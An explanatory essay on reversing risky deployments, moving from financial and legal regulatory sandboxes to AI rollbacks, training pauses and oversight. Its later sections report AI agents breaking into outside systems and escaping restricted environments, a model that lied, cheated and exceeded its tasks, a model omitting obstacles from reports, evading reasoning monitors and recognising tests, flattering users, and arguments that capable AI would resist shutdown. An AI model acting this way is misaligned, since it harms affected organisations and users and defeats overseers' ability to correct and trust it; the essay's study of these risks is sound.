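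The simplest protection is to keep the programme small. With less than about 0.4°C of cooling, operators could stop suddenly if they found serious harm. This would ease Collingridge's dilemma by letting them learn while change was still easy. But they would not notice harm that appears only at a larger scale, and if emissions kept rising, governments would be under growing pressure to exceed the limit.

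## Regulatory sandboxes: what happens when the exemption ends

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited exemption from rules that lets firms test a product with real customers. The exemption ends unless the regulator renews or replaces it, whereas an American drug approval continues until somebody ends it. A trial of a payment app can stop on a fixed date without much harm, as long as it has few customers and they get their money back, but stopping a large geoengineering programme that way could cause rapid warming.

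Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, opened the first sandbox to applicants in June 2016. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counts 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021.

### From application to exit

The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes the current British process:

1. The firm applies. It has to show that its product is new, would benefit consumers and needs the regulator's support.
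2. A panel of senior FCA staff decides, usually within 8 to 12 weeks of an initial check.
3. An accepted firm gets a case officer, who helps it prepare the test. If the firm needs a licence, it applies for a restricted one that covers only the agreed test.
4. The firm tests the product for about six months.
5. The firm leaves the sandbox and sends the FCA a final report within three months. If it wants to carry on, it applies to have the restrictions lifted.

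The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* requires a testing plan with a timeline, measures of success, a limit on customers or transactions, and an exit strategy. Case officers can add safeguards for a particular test. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), these have included extra capital and a qualified adviser who checks computer-generated advice.

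"Exemption" is a loose description of the British scheme. The FCA can waive some rules, but its *Regulatory Sandbox* says firms still need authorisation for any regulated activity. The tool the FCA has used most is the restricted licence. The restrictions stay until the FCA agrees to lift them, so a firm that does nothing can't expand beyond the test.

A test can end in several ways:

- **A full licence.** The FCA lifts the restrictions and the firm can sell to anyone.
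- **Closure.** The firm carries out its exit plan, or the regulator makes it stop.
- **More testing.** The regulator extends the test or accepts the firm again. Amplifi, which uses AI to make financial documents clearer, tested in the British sandbox in 2022–23 and got a second place in 2026, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*.
- **A new general rule.** The regulator changes the law for everyone, so nobody needs special permission. The FCA has been testing stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency) while it prepares a wider set of rules for crypto firms.

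*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) adds that some firms get legal advice and agree with the FCA that they never needed a licence.

### How British firms have fared

In the sandbox's first year, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 started testing. Some of the other nine couldn't find the partners they needed. In the first of that year's two groups, 75% of the accepted firms completed their tests, and about 90% of those were preparing for a wider launch. Most firms with a restricted licence later got a full one. One firm used its exit plan because too few customers had signed up.

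Later groups seem to have had more trouble getting started. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* reports that the sandbox had accepted 172 of 629 applications by the end of 2023. Only 44% of the accepted firms in wholesale finance tested their product, as did only 25% of those that wanted to turn shares in investment funds into digital tokens. Admission has also become harder. In 2025/26 the FCA accepted 10% of 142 applications, according to its *Theme 4*, compared with 34% in the first year.

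ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* (2020) reports that 80% of the firms admitted were still operating. Chatenay (2021), in *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator’s sandbox have collapsed*, cites a count in which 22% had gone out of business, which is nearly the same result. We can't tell from either figure whether the sandbox helped, because a regulator that rejects most applicants should end up with firms that were more likely to survive anyway.

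Two groups of economists tried to allow for this. Hellmann and his co-authors matched each sandbox firm with another high-growth start-up founded in the same year and industry. The sandbox firms averaged 22 employees, compared with 11 at the matched firms, and raised money in 17% of quarters, compared with 13%. But the FCA had mostly picked stronger firms. When the economists compared firms before and after they entered, they found no significant improvement, and they got similar results when they compared early entrants with later ones.

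*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) also compared early entrants with later ones, but found that entering a sandbox raised funding by 15% over two years. It also reports that sandbox firms were more likely to survive than comparable firms.

| Finding | Comparison | Does it allow for the selection of stronger firms? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of firms still operating | None | No |
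| More staff and more frequent fundraising (Hellmann and colleagues) | Outside firms of the same age and industry | Only partly |
| More likely to survive (Cornelli and colleagues) | Comparable firms | Only partly |
| No significant gain after entry (Hellmann and colleagues) | The same firms before entry, and later entrants | Mostly |
| 15% more funding after entry (Cornelli and colleagues) | Later entrants | Mostly |

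The last two results conflict, but the difference between them may be small. The first study's main comparisons include at most 46 sandbox firms, so it could easily have missed a modest gain. In the 2020 version of the second study, funding rose most in the first two quarters after entry, and the effect was no longer significant after four quarters. Many firms would still have been testing when the money arrived, so investors seem to have treated admission itself as an endorsement.

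Neither study measures whether customers were better off. According to the 2020 paper, it was too early to judge that or the effect on financial stability. These findings are more useful to investors than to a regulator deciding whether to let a firm continue.

### Utah's legal sandbox

In most of the United States, only lawyers can own a law firm or give legal advice. The Utah Supreme Court opened a sandbox in 2020 to test whether other kinds of provider could help people who can't afford a lawyer. Law360 reported at the time that the court had authorised the main changes for two years, after which it could end the programme or let it continue. The court let the programme continue, and the Utah State Bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office* describes it as being in its second phase, with authorisation until August 2027. By then the sandbox will have run for almost seven years.

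The sandbox grew, but mostly by admitting cautious projects. The *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* by IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, reports that the number of authorised providers rose from 11 to 51 by early 2024, and the services they had delivered from 612 to more than 76,000. But the sandbox had approved no provider in the high-innovation category, and the share of services involving lawyers rose from 72% to 79%. IAALS also found delays, changing policies and unclear demands for data.

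Starting in July 2023, the court overhauled the office that runs the sandbox, a change that the president of the Utah State Bar welcomed (Christiansen, 2023, in *The Sandbox 2.0*). The Bar, the state's lawyers' association, now houses the sandbox's operations. Some of its members compete with the firms in the sandbox, so it has a reason to prefer cautious entrants. The evidence doesn't show that it has kept anyone out, and a shortage of staff or good applications could also explain the pattern. Whatever the cause, the court will have little evidence about the boldest models when it decides what to do in 2027.

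The court can act against a provider in response to complaints, but a low complaint rate would be weak evidence of safety. Someone with a badly drafted will may never find out, and a tenant who loses a case may not know that better advice would have won it. The state's courts administrator, quoted by IAALS, says the court collects data to regulate providers, not to study access to justice. Researchers would need to review a sample of the work to find out whether clients did well, and compare it with lawyers' work or with the outcomes of people who get no help.

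### Sandboxes for AI

The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up national AI sandboxes. The law firm CMS reports that this year's amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 and let the EU's AI Office run its own sandbox. Cooley, another law firm, says the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026.

JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists agreements under Utah's AI scheme with ElizaChat, a mental health app for teenagers; Dentacor, which helps to diagnose dental conditions; and Doctronic, which renews prescriptions. Doctronic's agreement, announced in January 2026, runs for 12 months (Deseret News, 2026), as does the state's agreement with Legion Health (Utah Department of Commerce).

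State officials have an unusually strong right to end these tests. The statute, as published by FindLaw, lets them remove a participating company at any time, for any reason, and gives it no property right to stay. Each agreement must also limit the number and type of users. The FDA, by contrast, needed 30 months to get Makena off the market.

The right is only useful if officials know when to use it. Doctronic says its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. That leaves 100 disagreements in every 10,000 cases, and the figure doesn't show whether they were harmless differences or dangerous mistakes. A better trigger would be a set number of prescription renewals that an independent doctor judged unsafe.

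A bill on the Utah Legislature's website requires the state office to write criteria for a "limited extension" and report the results to legislators every year. Doctronic's first 12 months should end around the start of 2027. That will be an early test of how officials handle an expiry date.

### Do temporary exemptions become permanent?

Critics of sandboxes worry that a temporary exemption creates its own supporters. By the end of a test, the firm has customers who like the product and investors who want it to grow, and both can lobby for an extension. Officials who chose the firm may not want to admit that they chose badly.

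A sunset clause ends a law or programme on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. It is meant to make them reconsider, but it doesn't always do so. Utah's legal sandbox continued for years past its first deadline, and European regulators have kept renewing conditional drug authorisations when the studies they had ordered were overdue. Another Utah pilot, which pairs parents in child welfare cases with a social services specialist, was due to expire at the end of 2026. The Better Utah Institute describes a bill that would extend it to the end of 2031 and require a report, by October 2026, on whether it had affected the outcome of cases. Legislators who passed that bill would be agreeing to five more years before they saw the report.

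These examples show that a programme can be renewed before the evidence is available, but they don't show how often this happens or that lobbying was the cause. Renewal can also be justified. The parents' pilot may well be helping families, and Utah's court may have needed more than two years to learn anything useful about legal services.

Supporters of sandboxes reasonably reply that a successful test should lead to permanent permission. Tests are meant to find products worth allowing, so it isn't suspicious that most British firms with a restricted licence later got a full one. To judge the critics' claim, we would need to know how many firms tested badly and got a full licence anyway, which we can't work out from the total number of licences.

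But a small test can miss a rare harm, just as a canary release can miss a rare bug. If a product seriously harms one customer in 1,000, a test with 500 customers will probably show no cases. Six months is also too short to judge a pension. Even after a good test, it makes sense for the regulator to grant a full licence in stages and keep collecting data.

The limit on customers matters most during an extension. If it costs £50 to move each customer to another provider, closing a test with 500 customers costs £25,000. If the regulator extends the test and lets the firm grow to 50,000 customers, closing it costs £2.5 million and gives 50,000 people a reason to complain. A regulator that needs more time can extend the test but keep the old limit, so the cost of closing it doesn't rise while the regulator decides.

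Ending one firm's test may not reverse its wider effects. Hellmann and his co-authors found that after a start-up entered the British sandbox, more new firms tended to appear in the same industry within two or three quarters. The link was statistically significant at only some of the time gaps they checked, so it is suggestive at best. If the link is real, a regulator that ends one test may still face competitors who expect the same treatment.

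### What customers are owed when a firm stops

The FCA requires every sandbox firm to have a plan for closing the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. Under its standards, ordinary consumers shouldn't bear the risks of a test. They keep the right to complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and they can use the national compensation scheme if the firm fails. The FCA was willing to consider letting more sophisticated customers accept weaker protection, provided they knew what they were giving up.

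These rights work best when the harm is a loss of money. In many tests of sending money abroad through digital currencies, the FCA made firms guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Utah's AI agreements can also include restitution to users. A refund is a poor remedy for a patient who took the wrong medicine, so a test in health care needs a doctor who can step in while it is running.

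Customers may also need a replacement for the service. A Doctronic patient needs another way to renew a prescription before the tablets run out. ElizaChat is introducing its app in school districts in phases, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *ElizaChat*. A teenager who relies on the app will need a counsellor if the pilot ends. Legal cases are harder to hand over, because a new adviser has to learn the facts and may face a court deadline. If Utah's court decides to close its sandbox in August 2027, providers should stop taking on long cases well before then.

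Carrying out an exit plan costs money, and a firm that closes for lack of customers may have none left. Regulators can require the firm to set that money aside before it signs up its first customer.

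## Which of these methods work for AI systems

A sandbox firm that closes has to move its customers elsewhere, but an AI developer can switch every user to another model within about a day, provided that it never gave anyone a copy of the old one. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on machines they control. ChatGPT's answers are generated on those machines, so OpenAI can replace the model for everyone by changing what the machines run.

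Other developers publish the weights. They can release a corrected version later, but they can't delete the old one from other people's disks. Paul Roetzer, quoted by Marketing AI Institute, made this point about a faulty ChatGPT update in 2025. If the model had been open, he said, "you can't roll these things back". But publication also lets users keep running a version they like after the developer withdraws it.

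Withdrawing a model also does not undo its past actions. Any code it wrote for a hospital keeps running, and any company whose systems it broke into still has to find out what happened.

### A flattering update and a quick rollback

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users, and by the next day everyone had it. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

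On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the faulty update for three or four days.

OpenAI's means of reversing the update worked well, but the company had no trigger for using it. None of its pre-release tests measured flattery. The results of the tests it did run looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the good results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

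Users' approval had the same weakness as a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial. A thumbs-up is meant to show that an answer helped, but people may also give one because the answer flattered them. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The company had also started using thumbs-up ratings to train the model, and it believes this weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check.

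OpenAI has since promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when it can't measure the behaviour precisely. That gives the expert testers more influence, but managers still have to decide each time whether a vague worry is serious enough to block a release. A fixed trigger could supplement their judgment. For example, OpenAI could test each update on a standard set of conversations and block it if it endorses plainly harmful plans more often than the current version does.

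The rollback couldn't help somebody who had already acted on bad advice that weekend.

### When users wanted the old model back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) notes that OpenAI gave no notice period and that old conversations opened in the new model. One user quoted by Fortune (2025) compared the overnight change to "losing a piece of stability, solace, and love".

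Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and by 12 August they all had it. Software developers had kept access to the model, which probably made it easier to restore.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o as part of a product launch, so it lost little by bringing the model back. The choice would have been harder if OpenAI had removed the model because it was dangerous. Shortly before the launch, the company had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The people who depended on the model most may have had the best reasons to change, but they also stood to lose the most from a sudden withdrawal. Altman told reporters that "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by then, so even 0.1% would be 700,000 people.

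OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o was closer to a planned phase-out. The company made its newer models warmer and easier to customise, and waited while people moved to them. On 29 January 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. The six-month delay made the model much easier to withdraw, but many users would not call 15 days the "plenty of notice" that Altman had promised.

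A phase-out suits a model that people depend on, but is too slow if the model has a dangerous fault. A developer could prepare for that case by keeping a safer substitute ready, with a similar manner and access to the same conversations. OpenAI needed months to learn what GPT-4o's users would miss, so it makes sense for developers to learn this about their own models before an emergency.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

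In 2026 OpenAI had to stop models that it was still training or testing. Many were agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. During a test in July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped research in which models could run code or use the internet, then reviewed each project before letting it resume, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. It kept its largest training run on hold for longer.

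In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October.

During this pause, OpenAI practised dealing with the kind of failure that had just occurred, unlike Knight Capital's staff. It had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which engineers fixed before training resumed.

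But OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. In a review earlier in the year, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups haven't verified this.

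A training pause is easy to reverse because the developer keeps the weights and can resume training. But a pause doesn't help outsiders who have already been affected. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of those organisations may have to search their systems for damage or replace passwords. A regulator could require a developer to set aside money for such work before it gives its agents internet access, just as sandbox regulators can require firms to set aside money for refunds. Nobody has a good basis yet for deciding how much, since an agent's mistake might require a few hours of checking or shut down a hospital.

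In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model disregarded instructions, misled researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Cancelling Astra was much simpler than withdrawing GPT-4o because no customers relied on Astra yet.

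OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had complained that GPT-6.1 didn't stay within its authority or report its work to users well enough. The reporting problem may remain. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found the new model more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

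That comparison is with the older GPT-6, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-6.2 is better or worse than the model OpenAI cancelled. If OpenAI had published the score that GPT-6.1 failed to reach, outsiders could check whether its successor had reached it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once had a rule closer to a trigger. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels and the safeguards each level required. Under the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the company was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind.

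Anthropic dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when other developers weren't making similar commitments. Even so, thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

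Anthropic's defenders can argue that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. That risk is real, and it also makes one company's promise to pause a weak way to preserve the option of reversing course. The company will most want to rewrite the promise when competition makes it hard to keep, and nobody outside the company can stop it.

The newer policy relies more on published information. Anthropic writes reports on the risks of its models and publicly sets safety goals for itself. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. These reviews could produce better evidence of danger, but such evidence no longer automatically commits the company to a pause.

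Some of Anthropic's safety goals have deadlines. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan to find weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the outside testers it pays. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reports finishing in October 2026. Published deadlines let outsiders see when work is late, as they can at Asse II, though Anthropic can change its goals.

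On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next training run by six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will use the time to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its model weights against theft.

Nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it paused anyway, which shows that a developer can slow down without a binding pledge. But Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called the delay a precaution and said no particular safety risk had prompted it. The company chose when to stop and for how long. The old rule was meant for a harder situation, in which the safeguards had fallen behind and the company would have had to stop until they caught up.

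The cost of the pause is also unclear. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but Nolan reports that the shares rose on the news (*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). They had been trading for only 11 days and had already swung widely, so one day's rise is weak evidence of how investors would treat a year-long pause.

### A recall order from Brussels

A regulator can order a pause that a company doesn't want. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the European Union, or to withdraw or recall the model. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

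The European Commission's power to stop a model from being offered establishes who may order a reversal much better than a company policy does. It should work for a model that runs on the developer's machines, because the developer can block European customers. If the weights have been published, the Commission could stop the developer and other businesses from offering the model, but it would struggle to stop the use of private copies.

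The power also applies mainly to models on the market, but OpenAI's agents caused trouble during testing and training. A regulator that can act only after a commercial release would have missed the most serious of OpenAI's incidents. In his November essay, Amodei called for rules on assessing the risks of models that companies use internally.

### Approving AI like a drug

Some lawyers and researchers want regulators to approve AI systems before anyone can sell them. Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency for this in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), examine how approval would work for the most advanced models and find several problems with applying it, including the difficulty of defining the regulated product.

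A drug regulator can choose an endpoint, such as survival, because the company asks to sell a particular substance for a particular disease. People use a general AI model for programming, companionship and thousands of other tasks, so a regulator could not judge whether it works or is safe by any single endpoint. For example, GPT-4o was a mediocre choice for difficult programming, but many people loved it for creative writing.

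Accelerated approval is also hard to apply to AI because new versions come out so quickly. Drugs that moved from accelerated to full approval in the United States took a median of 3.2 years. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months later. At that rate there would be four or five versions a year, and a confirmatory study that took as long as the drug process would finish long after most people had stopped using the version it tested.

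Unlike a tablet, an AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 did. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, its results will make it look safer than it is. Regulators would have to disguise the tests or check a sample of the model's real work.

Supporters of approval can fairly answer that drug regulators didn't start with perfect endpoints either, and that developers will produce better evidence if they can't sell without it. Approval works best for a narrow use, such as renewing prescriptions, where the regulator can set a limit on unsafe decisions. The limit would apply to the service, so the company would have to meet it again whenever it changed the underlying model.

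Expiring permission is also easier to apply to a narrow service than to a general model. If a year's permission for a general model ran out without a decision, millions of people could lose a tool they used for work. The regulator could avoid this by barring new customers first and giving existing ones a fixed period to leave.

| Method | Model on the developer's machines | Published weights | Main difficulty |
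|---|---|---|---|
| Proof after release, with a deadline | Works for a narrow use | Can inform people who hold copies but can't bind them | New versions arrive before the proof does |
| Trigger fixed in advance | Works for faults that tests can measure | Works only before publication | The developer may write the trigger and change it later |
| Money set aside for exit | Pays for repairs, refunds and substitutes | Pays for repairs and refunds | Nobody can estimate the largest losses |
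| Rehearsed rollback | Works well | Doesn't reach existing copies | Past actions remain |
| Planned phase-out | Works well for users who depend on a model | Ends support, but copies keep running | Too slow in an emergency |
| Permission that expires | Works if a regulator can block access | Limits businesses that obey the law | Users press for renewal |

### Could a system prevent its own reversal?

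All these methods assume that the system won't interfere with people trying to stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that assumption for sufficiently capable AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can't reliably control what goals a system ends up with. A system that pursued the wrong goals and understood its situation would have a reason to avoid correction, since its developers would shut it down or change it. It might behave well until it could copy itself elsewhere or overpower the people in charge, and if it succeeded, nobody would get a second chance to correct it.

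Developers have to test their methods on AI systems too weak to resist, then rely on those methods for a system that can. Some writers compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. Many successful rollbacks of weak systems wouldn't show that a rollback will work on a system able to resist it.

This affects the calculation in the first section, where launching a project with an undo option was better than waiting only if the option worked more than 95% of the time. Suppose that nine in ten bad outcomes are ordinary faults, which the owner can reverse 99% of the time, and that in the other one the system prevents its own reversal. The option then works in 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.891 of bad cases. Launching is worth 22 + (40 × 0.891), or about 57.6, while waiting is worth 60. Even 57.6 may be too high, because the example assigns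 the same loss of 120 to every bad outcome, and losing control of a very capable system could be far worse.

The incidents of 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI's agents found ways to get out of restricted environments and to communicate between systems that were supposed to be isolated. The company's report on GPT-6.2 says that, in some tests, the model is better than GPT-6 at evading monitoring by software that reads its written reasoning.

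None of this shows that a current system can stop its developers from shutting it down. In the escape tests, OpenAI told the agents to try to get out. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Each time OpenAI decided to pause in 2026, it was able to.

The case for gradual deployment is that people learn from failures they can survive. OpenAI discovered the flattery problem only after millions of people had used the update. After a research model reached the internet in September 2026, the company looked for similar weaknesses and fixed those it found. If more capable systems fail in similar ways, and if early attempts to resist control are clumsy enough to notice, developers will have warnings to learn from. OpenAI makes a more modest claim, that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. It says it tests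 for known severe risks before release.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects. But he objects that Amodei barely argues for his claim that careful work can also make the risks of much more capable systems acceptable.

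Gradual deployment works well for faults that show themselves early and leave the developer in control, such as flattery, poor advice and many security failures. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is no reason to stop rehearsing rollbacks for these. Gradual deployment works poorly for a fault that stays hidden until the system can resist, because wider use would keep producing reassuring evidence until the failure. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the ability to resist will develop slowly enough for people to see failed attempts first. The escapes caught in 2026 suggest that some warnings come early, though we can't count the attempts that nobody noticed.

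If a system might resist being stopped, the decision to stop it has to come before anyone gives it the means to resist, and that may be well before its release. Waiting is worthwhile only if researchers can use the time to learn something, such as how to better detect a model's goals from its internal workings. Anthropic's November measures include a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. The wait comes at the right stage, but two weeks will help only if researchers have tests that the model can't recognise as tests.
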